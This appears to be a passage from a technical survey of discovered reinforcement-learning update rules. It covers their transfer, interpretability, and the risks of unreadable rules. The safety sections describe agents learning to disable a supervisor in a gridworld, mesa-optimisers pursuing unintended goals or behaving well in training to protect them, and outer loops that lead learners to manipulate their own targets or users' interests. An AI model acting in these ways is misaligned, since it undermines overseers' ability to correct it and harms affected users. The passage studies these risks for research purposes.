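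The results differed again in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points by delivering soup. The scores below for the untrained agents are derived from the changes that Luo and Li report.

| Pairing | Disco103 | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent with its training partner | 2.8 | 18.5 |
| Untrained agent with unfamiliar partners | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| Trained agent with unfamiliar partners | 10.0 | 3.0 |

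Disco103's agent did over three times as well as MAPPO's with unfamiliar partners. Luo and Li attribute this to MAPPO's rigid habits. Its agents spent 28% of the time colliding with or blocking unfamiliar partners, compared with 13% for Disco103's. However, both agents were less useful to strangers after training than before it, so the result is evidence only that Disco103's training did less damage to cooperation with strangers. Disco103's agent had also learned much less of the game, as its score with its own partner shows, so it may have had fewer habits to get in the way.

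Disco103 was also more sensitive than MAPPO to how its partner learned. In the wind task, Luo and Li varied how strongly one agent sheltered the other and whether the partner learned from the pair's shared experience or from a separate copy of the task. Disco103's average team return over training stayed near 0.30 at every shelter strength when experience was shared, but when it was separate, the return fell from −0.17 with no shelter to −0.49 at the greatest strength. MAPPO's average return stayed between 0.45 and 0.56 in all conditions.

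These patterns come from a single preprint about pairs of agents in small simulated tasks, although Luo and Li present several of them as laws. The ranking of Disco103 and MAPPO changed with the task, the length of training and the measure. The two methods also differ in their networks and their use of stored experience, so some of the differences in their results may have nothing to do with the discovered rule.

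### A rule trained for other learners

If a discovered rule does badly among other learners because the search never included them, an obvious remedy is to include them. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for games in which the players' interests partly conflict. The best-known example is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the paper's version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Ordinary learners each treat the other as a fixed part of the environment, and they often end up defecting against each other. Opponent shaping means choosing one's own updates to steer what the other player learns.

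The discovered rule, DUOS, updates the agent after every 20-round match. The rule receives the agent's payoffs and a record of both players' actions, but not the opponent's policy or learning rule. It returns a change in the log-odds of cooperating for each of five situations (the opening round and the four possible outcomes of the previous round). For example, if the agent cooperates half the time in one situation, its log-odds there are 0, and adding 1.1 raises its probability of cooperating to 75%.

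During the search, the rule's agents played copies of themselves 40% of the time, simple learners another 40%, and, for the remaining 20%, opponents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. Lee and colleagues then trained new opponents to exploit the rule and added them to the mixture. In a simple zero-sum game, this cut how much an exploiter could gain from 0.376 to 0.144.

DUOS learned to treat different opponents differently. When it played a copy of itself, both players cooperated in 93% of rounds. Against a simple learner, DUOS cooperated in only 16% of rounds by the end, while its opponent cooperated in 93%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match, the simple learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds, so DUOS had obtained its cooperation through the way its policy changed over time. Nobody had specified this exploitation,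 and the search rewarded only the agent's own return, except in games against a copy, where it credited both players with their average return.

In tournaments of five games, DUOS had the highest average score of the four methods that played all of them, although it came first only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It used the rule it had learned there to play Chicken and Stag Hunt, which differ from the Prisoner's Dilemma only in their payoffs. The rule transferred, but a rule trained on Chicken itself scored 2.11 points per round instead of 1.81, and one trained on Stag Hunt gained 0.25 points. In Coin Game, which takes place on a grid, Lee and colleagues needed a different form of rule that could only scale an ordinary policy gradient. The search left the scale at about 1, which made the rule equivalent to REINFORCE. Training on Coin Game itself could not help because this form of rule could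 not express a better strategy.

### Which differences have mattered

The clearest evidence is that the type of task affects how well a discovered rule works. GREMLIN kept almost all of its performance on new random games but lost much of it on human-designed ones, and GROOVE improved LPG's transfer by changing only the training environments. These results are easier to interpret than a comparison of Disco103 with DQN, because the first tests the same rule on different games and the second trains the same design on different environments.

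Some rankings of discovered and hand-designed rules have reversed as training got longer, sometimes in the discovered rule's favor. Disco103 often needed more steps than hand-designed methods before its strengths appeared. A short test is therefore weak evidence of how a rule will perform in a long training run, and the rule's score during discovery isn't enough to establish this if the search used training runs of a different length.

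A score's meaning changes most when other agents are also learning. Disco103 could raise a team's return while its own agent got worse, and the benchmarks used in its search could not reveal this. DUOS shows that a search can prepare a rule for opponents that are also learning, at least in very small games.

There is less evidence about the size of the agent's network. Oh and colleagues found that DiscoRL works for agents larger than those used to discover it, but some learned optimisers failed on models much larger than those they were trained on. For smaller agents, the main evidence is Gaspard's test, which would have to be repeated with one condition changed at a time to isolate the effect of size.

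## What researchers have found inside discovered rules

Testing a rule in new environments shows where it fails but not why. If engineers understood how the rule computes its updates, they might predict some failures without training an agent in every environment. They can already inspect every weight of a published rule, but they lack an interpretation of those weights.

Researchers can try to decode what information the rule's internal state contains. They can also change that state and check whether the agents' training suffers, or try to write down an algorithm that produces the same updates and is short enough to follow. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, a rule's memory might record how long training has lasted without that information affecting any update.

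### Taking apart small learned optimisers

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, analysed four small learned optimisers. Each is a recurrent network that handles every weight of the model it trains separately. Its only input is the gradient g for that weight, and it keeps a memory h, which is a list of numbers:

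$$h\leftarrow F(h,g),\qquad \Delta\theta=w\cdot h$$

F is the recurrent network, and w is a fixed list of factors that turn the memory into a weight change. Ordinary momentum fits the same pattern, with a single number h as its memory. F might be 0.9h + g, and w is the learning rate with a minus sign. In the learned optimisers, the memory contains many numbers and F is a complicated nonlinear function, so the formula alone doesn't show how they work.

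The researchers trained each optimiser on one of four kinds of problem. Two were linear regression and finding the lowest point of the Rosenbrock function, which has a curved valley. In the other two, the optimiser trained a classifier, either for a toy set of points (8,577 weights) or for handwritten digits (82,250 weights). On its own problem, each optimiser had a lower average loss over a run than momentum, Adam and RMSProp (which divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients). The comparison was demanding because the researchers tuned each hand-designed method by trying 2,500 random combinations of settings.

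At any moment the memory is fixed, so the next weight change depends only on the gradient, and the researchers could plot one against the other. They call this graph the update function, and its slope is the effective learning rate. Familiar techniques change the graph in recognisable ways.

| Technique | Effect on the graph | Problems where the learned optimiser did this |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | The whole line shifts up or down | All four |
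| Gradient clipping | The line flattens at large gradients | Strongly on Rosenbrock, hardly at all on linear regression |
| Learning-rate schedule | The slope changes with time, whatever the gradients | Linear regression and digits |
| Learning-rate adaptation | The slope falls after large gradients | All four, but by a different mechanism on digits |

The graph describes a single step. To see how the memory changes across steps, Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for fixed points, which are states of the memory that F leaves almost unchanged while the gradient stays the same. Near such a point, any smooth function is nearly linear, and linear systems are easy to analyse.

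Suppose the memory has only two numbers. With a gradient of zero, each step multiplies its distance from the fixed point by

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.2\\0.2&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

A displacement of (1, 1) becomes (0.9, 0.9), and one of (1, −1) becomes (0.5, −0.5). Every other displacement is a mixture of these two. For example, (2, 0) is their sum, and it becomes (1.4, 0.4). The memory therefore behaves like two separate running totals, one that keeps 90% of its value at each step and one that keeps 50%. In general, each total follows

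$$v_j\leftarrow\beta_j v_j+\alpha_j g+\text{constant}$$

Apart from the constant, this is the formula for momentum. The factors $\beta_j$, here 0.9 and 0.5, are the eigenvalues of the matrix, and a large memory has many eigenvalues. In three of the four optimisers, the memory always settled at a single fixed point, and one or two of these totals seemed to produce nearly all the momentum. The digit optimiser spread momentum over several totals.

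The clearest result came from an optimiser for linear regression partway through its training. A single total dominated its memory, and the total's β and learning rate matched the best momentum settings for that problem. When the researchers ran this total without the rest of the network, the resulting formula, which had only two constants, reproduced the optimiser's behaviour almost exactly. With more training, however, the optimiser began to outperform momentum, and the formula no longer fully described it.

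The other mechanisms are also visible in the graph or in how the memory changes. On Rosenbrock, the curve levels off for large gradients, which keeps a step taken outside the valley from sending the parameters far away. On digits, the curve bends back, so a very large gradient produces a smaller step than a moderately large one. Several separately trained optimisers did this, and the researchers could not explain what purpose it served.

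To find schedules, researchers gave the optimiser gradients of zero and watched its memory drift from its starting state to a fixed point. The drift did not change θ, because it was orthogonal to w, but it did change the slope of the graph, which is the effective learning rate. This rate first rose and then fell, like the warm-up and decay that engineers program by hand. These optimisers have no input for the number of steps, so the drift tracked time instead.

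The researchers found learning-rate adaptation when they held the gradient at values other than zero. Each value had its own fixed point, and on three of the problems these points formed an S-shaped curve. A run of large gradients moves the optimiser's memory towards one end of the curve, where the slope is shallower and the learning rate is therefore lower. RMSProp has a similar effect, but it stores an average of squared gradients and divides by its square root. The lowest learning rates on the curve roughly matched the best constant rate for momentum. This may explain why the learned optimisers did better, since a constant rate must be low enough for the largest gradient, while the learned optimisers could speed up when gradients were small.

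The digit optimiser also gave different layers different learning rates, although it never received any information about layers. Gradient sizes vary between layers, so it may have used them to distinguish one layer from another. Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation and that the optimiser may have been responding to something else. They also say they have no overall account of how the mechanisms work together.

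### Larger optimisers

These tiny optimisers each took a few hours to train on one TPU core, compared with about 4,000 TPU-months for VeLO. The gradient is their only input, so a graph of weight change against gradient describes them well. VeLO's inputs also include momentum at several timescales, squared gradients and averages of the loss, according to *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*. Its LSTMs also generate new weights for the small networks that update the model. A graph for VeLO would therefore hold only for one setting of the other inputs, and its shape could change when the LSTMs generate new weights.

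The formulas that Zheng and colleagues fitted to LSTM optimisers contained similar mechanisms. The researchers also used each formula's coefficients to estimate the average age of the gradients that contributed to an update. It was 25 steps for the 2016 design of Andrychowicz and colleagues, compared with 9 for momentum with a factor of 0.9. The optimisers that Zheng and colleagues studied were also trained on small problems, and the best formula explained 88% of the variation in its network's output. The recurring mechanisms are good evidence about how small recurrent optimisers work, but much weaker evidence about VeLO.

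### Changing Disco103's memory

DiscoRL's developers analysed the predictions of agents trained with Disco57. Luo instead examined Disco103's lifetime memory, a recurrent network that keeps its state from an agent's first update to its last. Luo interfered with this memory while agents trained and measured how well they learned.

| Condition | What happens to the lifetime memory |
|---|---|
| Live | The rule updates it as usual |
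| Zeroed | Luo resets it to zero after every update |
| Frozen | Luo keeps restoring the state it had at a chosen point in the same agent's training |
| Transplanted | A new agent starts with another agent's memory, which the rule then updates as usual |
| Clamped | A new agent starts with another agent's memory, and Luo restores it after every update |

In all five conditions, the rule's weights stay as published and the agent's weights continue to change. The replay buffer, which stores past experience for the agent to learn from, also works normally. Any difference in the results therefore comes from the lifetime memory.

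### Rewards a thousand times larger or smaller

Multiplying every reward by 1,000 doesn't change which policy is best, but it can ruin training. In the game Catch, A2C scored 0.99 with normal rewards and almost 0 when they were 1,000 times larger or smaller. PopArt, a hand-designed way of normalising values, fixed the problem for large rewards but not for small ones.

To compare agents across scales, Luo divided the return by the reward multiplier a and placed the result between random and perfect play:

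$$S=\frac{R_a/a-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{perfect}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

Random play on Catch earns −0.75 on average and perfect play earns 1. If rewards are 1,000 times larger and an agent's average return is 825, then S = (0.825 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 0.9. The table gives the average of the middle half of 12 agents for each condition. In the last column, the memory is live, but Luo froze the rule's running averages of advantages and prediction errors.

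| Reward multiplier | Live memory | Zeroed memory | Live memory, frozen averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.828 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.977 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0.976 | 0.176 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

Agents with a live memory scored at least 0.8 across reward sizes spanning six powers of ten, while agents with a zeroed memory did so across only three, from 1 to 1,000. The two conditions scored almost the same at the normal reward size, so an ordinary test on Catch would have suggested that the memory does nothing.

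In the last column, where the running averages were frozen, agents failed at the two smallest scales even though the memory was live. The memory is necessary at those scales but not sufficient. In summarizing the result, Luo credits the memory with the extra three powers of ten but omits the role of the averages.

The figure of six powers of ten is also uncertain. The score of 0.828 at the smallest scale has an uncertainty interval from 0.55 to 0.93, and in another of Luo's experiments agents with a live memory scored only 0.679 at that scale. Five powers of ten is a safer estimate. The effect is not in doubt, because the zeroed agents still fail at scales of 0.01 and 0.1, where the live ones do well.

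Luo also checked whether the pattern came from how DiscoRL represents values, as probabilities over 601 points. Two other representations gave the same pattern. With all three, zeroing the memory lowered performance by 0.82 to 0.96 points at the smallest scale.

How much the memory matters depends on the task. In a version of Catch with more frequent rewards, agents could handle six powers of ten in reward scale with the memory active, but only three with it zeroed. In a version with longer episodes, they could handle three with it active and two with it zeroed. In a simplified Breakout, zeroing the memory didn't reduce the number of reward scales agents could handle. In a simplified Freeway, agents with a zeroed memory hardly learned even with normal rewards, earning about a ninetieth as much as agents with an active memory.

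### Transplanting a memory

Zeroing the memory doesn't show whether its contents have to suit the task. To test this, Luo trained donor agents for 400 updates and gave their memories to new agents, which then trained for 2,000 updates with rewards 1,000 times smaller than normal.

| Memory at the start | Rule updates it afterwards | Luo restores it after every update |
|---|---|---|
| From an agent with the same small rewards | 0.90 | 0.93 |
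| From an agent with rewards a million times larger | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Random numbers | 0.68 | 0.44 |

Agents that started with an empty memory scored 0.68, and those whose own memory Luo froze after 400 updates scored 0.67, so the memory doesn't have to keep changing as long as its contents suit the size of the rewards. Unsuitable contents did the most damage when Luo prevented the rule from correcting them. Frozen memory from an agent with huge rewards did more harm than random numbers, so the harm didn't come just from using contents that weren't the agent's own.

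Luo compared the conditions separately for each random seed to estimate how much clamping adds to the harm from an unsuitable memory. The estimate is 0.39, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.86, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain. When the new agents had rewards 1,000 times larger than normal, every kind of memory gave a score of about 0.99, which fits the earlier result that zeroing is harmless with large rewards.

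The memory also contains information about reward size. At the end of training on Catch, differences in reward scale accounted for at least 97% of the variation between memories, and the rest was between agents with the same scale. Luo altered the memory along particular directions to find which parts carry the information that affects learning, but none of eight comparisons showed a clear effect. The memory as a whole affects learning and reflects the reward scale, but nobody has traced how the information about reward scale influences learning.

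### Why learning curves alone would have misled

Comparing behaviour alone can lead to the wrong explanation, as Luo's test with reversed actions shows. Disco103 seemed to recover much faster than DQN, and someone looking only at the learning curves would conclude that the discovered rule adapts better to change, perhaps with the help of its lifetime memory.

The difference came mainly from old data in DQN's replay buffer, which held 100,000 transitions. The change came after 87,000 steps, and 43,500 steps later, 56,500 of the stored transitions were still from before it. DQN kept learning from these that the action for left moved the paddle left, when it now moved the paddle right. Disco103's buffer held 28,672 transitions (1,024 sequences of 28), so it contained no old data about 30,000 steps after the change.

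Luo also tried a second kind of change, moving the reward. The table gives Disco103's average score minus DQN's after each change, so a positive number means Disco103 did better.

| DQN's replay buffer | Reversed actions | Moved reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 transitions | +0.52 | +0.48 |
| 28,672 transitions, as in Disco103 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
| 100,000, emptied at the change | −0.32 | −0.09 |

With buffers of equal size, DQN did better than Disco103 when the actions changed, but Disco103 stayed slightly ahead when the reward moved. Disco103 fell behind on the moved reward only when Luo emptied DQN's buffer, and even then Disco103's agents finished with a nearly perfect score, while DQN's reached 0.79. Old data therefore explain most, but not all, of Disco103's apparent advantage. The two systems also sample their data and schedule their updates differently, so using equal buffers does not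 completely isolate the effect of the learning rule.

Luo also found that agents could recover from having their actions reversed even if their lifetime memory never recorded the change. When Luo froze the memory 500 updates before the reversal, agents had an average score of 0.55 afterward, compared with 0.56 for agents whose memory kept updating.

In a similar test, Luo switched off training for the agent's learned predictions y and z and for the prediction of its next policy. On an 8 × 8 grid, this made almost no difference to the final score on unchanged Catch, and agents recovered slightly faster from changes. On a 16 × 16 grid, the final score fell from 0.99 to 0.22. The agent therefore needs at least one of these predictions for the harder task, though the test does not show which.

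### How strong the audit is

The audit is a preprint by a single author, and its experiments use small games with 8 to 18 agents per condition. Luo also tried the full Atari version of Pong, but none of the 30 agents learned to play, and at one checkpoint the first layer of their networks had completely stopped responding. The results therefore provide little evidence about the large image-processing agents for which Disco103 set its records. Luo's package contains the analysis scripts, but not the training code or the data from individual runs. Outsiders can still repeat the main tests, because the rule's weights are public and the interventions are simple.

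The causal claim is stronger than those limits might suggest. Zeroing changes one thing, and on Catch with rewards 100 times smaller, it turns near-perfect agents into agents that learn almost nothing. If that change were not the cause, a difference that large would require a serious error in the experiment.

Luo also applied the method to OPEN, the learned optimiser for reinforcement learning, which has its own recurrent memories. Zeroing them had a clear effect in only one of six comparisons, where it reduced the reward by about 4%. Agents trained with OPEN did well in all six, so its recurrent memory seems to contribute little in these games. Researchers therefore can't infer that a rule relies on a recurrent network just because its design includes one.

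### How well each rule is understood

| Rule | Contents decoded | Shown to matter | Algorithm written down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-regression optimiser, partway through training | Yes, a running total of gradients | Yes, the total alone reproduces the behaviour | Yes, momentum |
| The four finished small optimisers | Partly | Partly | No, only separate mechanisms |
| LPO | Yes, as a map of its two basic quantities | Yes, by training agents with a simpler formula | Approximately, as DPO |
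| LPG | Partly, the predictions contain values at several horizons | Not for that information | No |
| Disco57 | Partly, the predictions reflect coming rewards and policy entropy | Yes for the predictions, not for each kind of information | No |
| Disco103 | Partly, the lifetime memory reflects reward size | Yes for the memory as a whole | No |
| OPEN | No | Little effect from its recurrent memory | No |

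Researchers can write down only the rules with the fewest inputs. LPO's inputs all come from a probability ratio and an advantage, and the small optimisers receive only a gradient.

A written algorithm for Disco103 would have to return nearly the same targets as the network for any sequence of experience and any state of the lifetime memory. The audit doesn't provide such an algorithm, so an engineer can't use it to predict what target the rule will return for a particular action. It does give the engineer reasons to keep the lifetime memory when resuming an interrupted run, to avoid very small rewards, and not to reuse a memory from a task with much larger rewards.

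## What an unreadable rule does to predictions about the trained agent

Nobody can yet read the goals of a large trained agent from its weights, so engineers often reason from what its training rewarded and which behaviour each update made more likely. If the learning rule is also unreadable, they lose part of that reasoning. How much they lose depends on how much a readable rule would reveal about the agents it trains.

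### What people can work out from a written rule

A written rule has a stated objective, and its predictions have a fixed meaning. In simple settings, proofs also show where learning ends up. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) has no such proof, although its predictions converged in their grid-world test.

People can sometimes also derive a failure before training. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, did this for agents whose supervisor sometimes overrides their actions. They proved that different written rules, given the same rewards, produce agents that respond differently to the supervisor.

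Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The short route crosses a tile where, half the time, a supervisor replaces the action "forward" with "stop", which ends the episode with no reward. The agent can first make a detour, with a penalty of 0.2, to a button that disables the supervisor. Rewards are not discounted. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a set of small test environments, including one with a similar layout.

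| Rule | Value of the short route | Value of the detour | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies, applied to the agent itself | 0.5 | 0.8 | To disable the supervisor |
| Q-learning | 1 | 0.8 | To take the short route |
| Sarsa, using the action that actually happened | 0.5 | 0.8 | To disable the supervisor |
| Sarsa, using the action the agent chose | 1 | 0.8 | To take the short route |

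Evolution strategies compare only total rewards. Q-learning and Sarsa, two hand-written rules, learn a value for each action by adding its reward to the value of a next action. On the tile, "forward" is worth 1 because it leads to the goal whenever it happens, and "stop" is worth 0. Q-learning always uses the best next action, so the supervisor has no effect on the value of the short route. Sarsa uses a single next action, so the value it learns for the short route depends on whether that action is the agent's choice or the supervisor's replacement.

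*AI Safety Gridworlds* had instead argued that Q-learning is indifferent to interruptions because it is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy from the behaviour of another. But the second version of Sarsa is on-policy and also ignores the supervisor, so Langlois and Everitt concluded that the distinction does not predict how agents respond. Specialists had drawn the wrong general lesson from two short formulas, and others could correct it with a proof because the formulas were available to analyse.

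These proofs concern what agents learn in the long run in environments with a finite number of states. A developer can use them to choose between behaviours in advance, but they don't identify one rule as the safest, because an agent that ignores a supervisor's changes to its actions also fails to avoid damage to itself. LPG's targets come from an LSTM, which has no single symbol that determines which behaviour the agent learns, so a developer would have to train agents with LPG in such an environment and observe what they do.

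Familiar settings can also lose their usual effect. Setting the discount to 0 makes a temporal-difference learner value only immediate reward, but LPG's structure does not guarantee that its agents will respond the same way.

### How much survives in deep networks

Even with a hand-written rule, these advantages are smaller in practice. The convergence proof for temporal-difference learning does not extend to deep networks, where an update for one state also changes the predictions for others.

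In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) point out that the stated objective of many deep agents differs from the score researchers use to judge them. Their designers discount later rewards even when the score doesn't, or treat the loss of one life in a game as the end of the episode. These changes can help agents learn. In a chain of nine states, Hessel and colleagues found that agents learned best with a discount between 0.5 and 0.9, and did worse with values closer to 1, even though those values were closer to the true objective.

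Another common change is to clip rewards to the range from −1 to 1, so that the same settings work in games with very different scores. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points. DQN, the standard deep version of Q-learning, counts this as 1. In most Atari games, it therefore maximises how often rewards arrive instead of their sum, which sometimes leads to qualitatively different behaviour.

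A written rule therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent learns what its designers wanted. But because the clipping is a line in a program, anyone who reads it can predict what kind of mistake it will cause.

### Two rules that the usual tests cannot separate

Suppose rule A learns from raw rewards and rule B from the same rewards after clipping. Without discounting, they maximise

$$G_A=\sum_t r_t\qquad\text{and}\qquad G_B=\sum_t \text{clip}(r_t,-1,1)$$

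As long as every reward lies between −1 and 1, the two rules make exactly the same updates. Two agents, one trained with each rule, would end up identical if they had the same starting weights and the same random numbers, so neither a behavioural test nor a perfect tool for reading networks could tell them apart.

The difference appears when agents train with larger rewards.

| Option | Total under rule A | Total under rule B |
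|---|---|---|
| Two rewards of 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A single reward of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Two rewards of 1, then a penalty of −100 | −98 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Given a choice between two rewards of 1 and a single reward of 5, A's agent learns to take the 5 and B's agent learns to take the two 1s. B's agent also learns to accept a penalty of 100 in exchange for two rewards of 1 if the only alternative is nothing. If a search had produced rule B and nobody could read it, the rule would have carried an unstated objective into the new environment.

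The search for LPG left open whether the rule clips large rewards. In Oh and colleagues' training environments, every object and every delayed reward was worth 1 or −1, so a rule that clipped larger rewards would have scored exactly as well as one that didn't. LPG is an LSTM, which passes its inputs through functions that level off at large values, so it could clip rewards gradually without anyone having intended it.

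Only part of DiscoRL's rule is readable, which limits what people can predict about the trained agent. The value function is hand-written and uses the compression formula f described earlier, which shrinks large returns. Luo points out that the agent averages the compressed values before reversing the compression. This recovers the return exactly if it is certain. But if the return is equally likely to be 0 or 8, the compressed values are 0 and 2.008, and their average, 1.004, converts back to about 3, although the true average is 4. Likewise, an even chance of losing 8 or nothing has a value of about −3 instead of −4. Anyone with the formula can therefore predict that the agent's value function will understate uncertain gains and losses. However, nobody can derive how this affects the agent's behaviour, because the policy's targets come from the meta-network.

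### Objectives that training does not pin down

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the best-known account of how an unintended goal can arise. They call the learning algorithm the base optimiser, and the criterion it uses to select a trained network the base objective. The trained network may itself be an optimiser, which they define as a system that searches through options for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective the mesa-objective.

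Training favours networks that behave well, whatever their internal objective. In one example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there, but lead to different behaviour if the doors are blue and other objects are red. In another example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and only the lamp earns reward. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but an agent that values pressing the button behaves just like one that values the light, so selecting agents by their behaviour can't separate the two.

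Hubinger and his co-authors set aside the search for learning algorithms, which they call meta-optimisation. In their terms, LPG and gradient descent together form the base optimiser, and the outer loop is the meta-optimiser that produced it. They consider work such as RL², where the trained network does its own learning, the meta-learning research closest to mesa-optimisation. They therefore make no direct claim about rules like LPG or DiscoRL. Applying their argument to these rules means moving it up one level, with the outer loop as the optimiser and the rule as what it selects.

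The outer loop scores a rule by its agents' returns, so two rules that lead to equal returns in the training environments get the same score. LPG's grid worlds may be another source of ambiguity, besides clipping. Eight of them had both good and bad objects. In six of these, the bad objects were more likely to end the episode, and in the other two, both kinds always ended it. The rule receives a flag when an episode ends, and in most of these eight worlds a mild bias against that flag would have steered agents away from bad objects. A strong bias would have reduced agents' reward in the two worlds where good objects always ended the episode too. It is unknown whether LPG has such a bias, but one would matter in an environment where the episode ends because someone switches the agent off.

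The argument is weaker for goals and planning. A frozen update rule can turn experience into targets without searching through options or representing an objective. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar distinction with a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without optimising for anything. A rule that clips rewards would be like the bottle cap, because its "objective" only describes where its updates lead. Their most serious scenario, in which a system behaves well during training to protect a different objective, requires the system to be able to model its own training. There is no evidence that any published update rule does this.

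One of their suggestions is to write the optimisation procedure by hand and let the network supply only the objective, to make the network less likely to learn an optimisation procedure of its own. LPG and DiscoRL have this structure, since the meta-network supplies the targets and ordinary gradient descent moves the agent towards them. This reduces the need for the rule to do its own search, but it also means that the unreadable part determines what the agent learns.

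A discovered rule could also affect an agent's goals by making some solutions easier to reach than others. Hubinger and colleagues note that a systematic bias in how the base optimiser changes a network could influence which objective the network ends up with. Nobody chose the biases of a discovered rule. But Hubinger (2020) acknowledges in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that researchers don't understand their models' biases very well even with ordinary training methods, so switching from Adam to a learned optimiser replaces one poorly understood bias with another.

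### Whether this has happened

No published experiment appears to show a discovered update rule that systematically gives its agents a goal other than the one its designers intended. The closest evidence comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which studied the effects of adding an outer loop to ordinary training.

In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of 0. Predicting 0 for both gives the lowest expected error in the current round. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first has no randomness in the next round. Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. Always predicting 0 for both then gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 but removes the error on the first,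 so the total falls to about 1.25. The learner can therefore reduce its error by changing what it has to predict.

Gradient descent on the current error never finds this strategy, because the benefit arrives a round later. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. This outer loop selected learners that had made their own future predictions easier, and the behaviour became common even though the performance measure had not changed. In a simulation of content recommendation, the same outer loop produced systems that changed users' interests earlier, faster and to a greater extent.

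Another test used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past choices. Its discount was 0, so it was meant to consider only the current round and always defect. With the outer loop, it sometimes learned to cooperate with its future self. FRODO, the system that learns its objective during a single lifetime, showed a harmless version of this effect when its agent learned to catch pellets that landed after the end of its three-step updates. In both cases, the outer loop had a longer horizon than the inner one, and the agent's behaviour reflected the longer horizon.

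This is good evidence that an outer loop can change what an agent pursues while the stated reward stays the same. It is weaker evidence about discovered rules, because population-based training selects the learners directly by copying the weights of successful ones, while the search for LPG discards each agent at the end of its lifetime and keeps only the rule. Q-learning sometimes failed Krueger and colleagues' tests without any outer loop, so hand-written rules can also cause this kind of surprise.

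Other studies have found traits that a rule carried over from its search, but not new goals. Luo and Li argue that Disco103 cannot account for how its agent's updates change what a partner learns next, because no environment in its search responded to the agent in that way. This limits what the agent can learn, and ordinary PPO has the same limit. DUOS exploits simple opponents, but this serves the objective Lee and colleagues chose, which was the agent's own payoff. Luo's audit of Disco103 measured how well agents learn and did not measure which goals they pursue.

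To demonstrate a changed goal, an experiment would have to show that the agents can reach both options and still reliably prefer the wrong one. If an agent trained with LPG takes two rewards of 1 and leaves the reward of 5, it may never have found the 5. A failure to learn would be a much less plausible explanation if many LPG agents had all collected the 5 during training and still made this choice, while A2C agents learned to take the 5.

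### Reasons to think the extra problem is manageable

A discovered rule is usually much simpler than the agents people want to understand. Even DiscoRL's meta-network has fewer than a million weights. A small rule has less room for complicated behaviour, and researchers can study it more thoroughly. But a mistake in a single line of code, such as the line that does clipping, can do as much harm as a mistake in a larger rule.

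Limits on the rule's inputs are a stronger safeguard than its size. LPG receives neither observations nor the identity of actions, so it cannot treat red objects differently or favor the action "left". In DUOS, Lee and colleagues apply the rule a second time with the two actions relabelled and average the results, so the names of the actions cannot affect the update. People can establish such limits without understanding the weights. The remaining risks involve quantities the rule does receive, such as the size of rewards, the discount and the end of an episode.

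A frozen rule is also reusable, so researchers can test it on as many new agents as their computing power allows. Luo's experiment on reward sizes alone used 1,008 training runs. Gaspard froze his rule after a search in which agents trained for at most 1 million steps, then trained new agents for 4 million. What researchers learn about a rule in one project also helps in the next, whereas what they learn about a single agent may not apply to another. Reusability is probably the best reply to the argument about two layers of opacity, and it helps with clipping, which a single test with rewards of 5 would reveal.

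But a person has to think of that test. Someone who reads rule B sees the word "clip" and knows to try larger rewards, while someone who can't read the rule has to guess which of its inputs might cause trouble. Freezing the weights also doesn't make every update repeatable, because Disco103's targets depend on its lifetime memory too, so tests on new agents cover only the histories those agents had.

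This objection is much weaker for a learned optimiser, because the loss stays readable and an engineer can see whether it clips rewards. The engineer is still uncertain how closely the optimiser follows that loss and which of the many possible solutions the agent will reach. The argument that there is a second layer of opacity is strongest for LPG and DiscoRL, where the meta-network itself sets the targets that the policy moves towards.

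## Checking and constraining discovered rules

An overseer who cannot read a rule can still control what information reaches it, limit what its outputs can do, and test the agents it trains. They can also ask for records of the search that produced the rule.

### Limits built into the rule

Restricting the inputs of Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) only partly restricts what it can respond to. The rule receives no observations, so it cannot respond directly to a colour or a place. It can still do so indirectly through the agent's predictions, which it does receive. The agent computes these from its observations, and LPG's targets determine what they come to track. If a red light always comes on just before an episode ends, for example, the predictions may come to distinguish the states with the light, and the rule can then treat those states differently. The restriction does prevent the rule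 from responding to anything in the observations that has no connection with rewards, episode endings or the agent's own behaviour.

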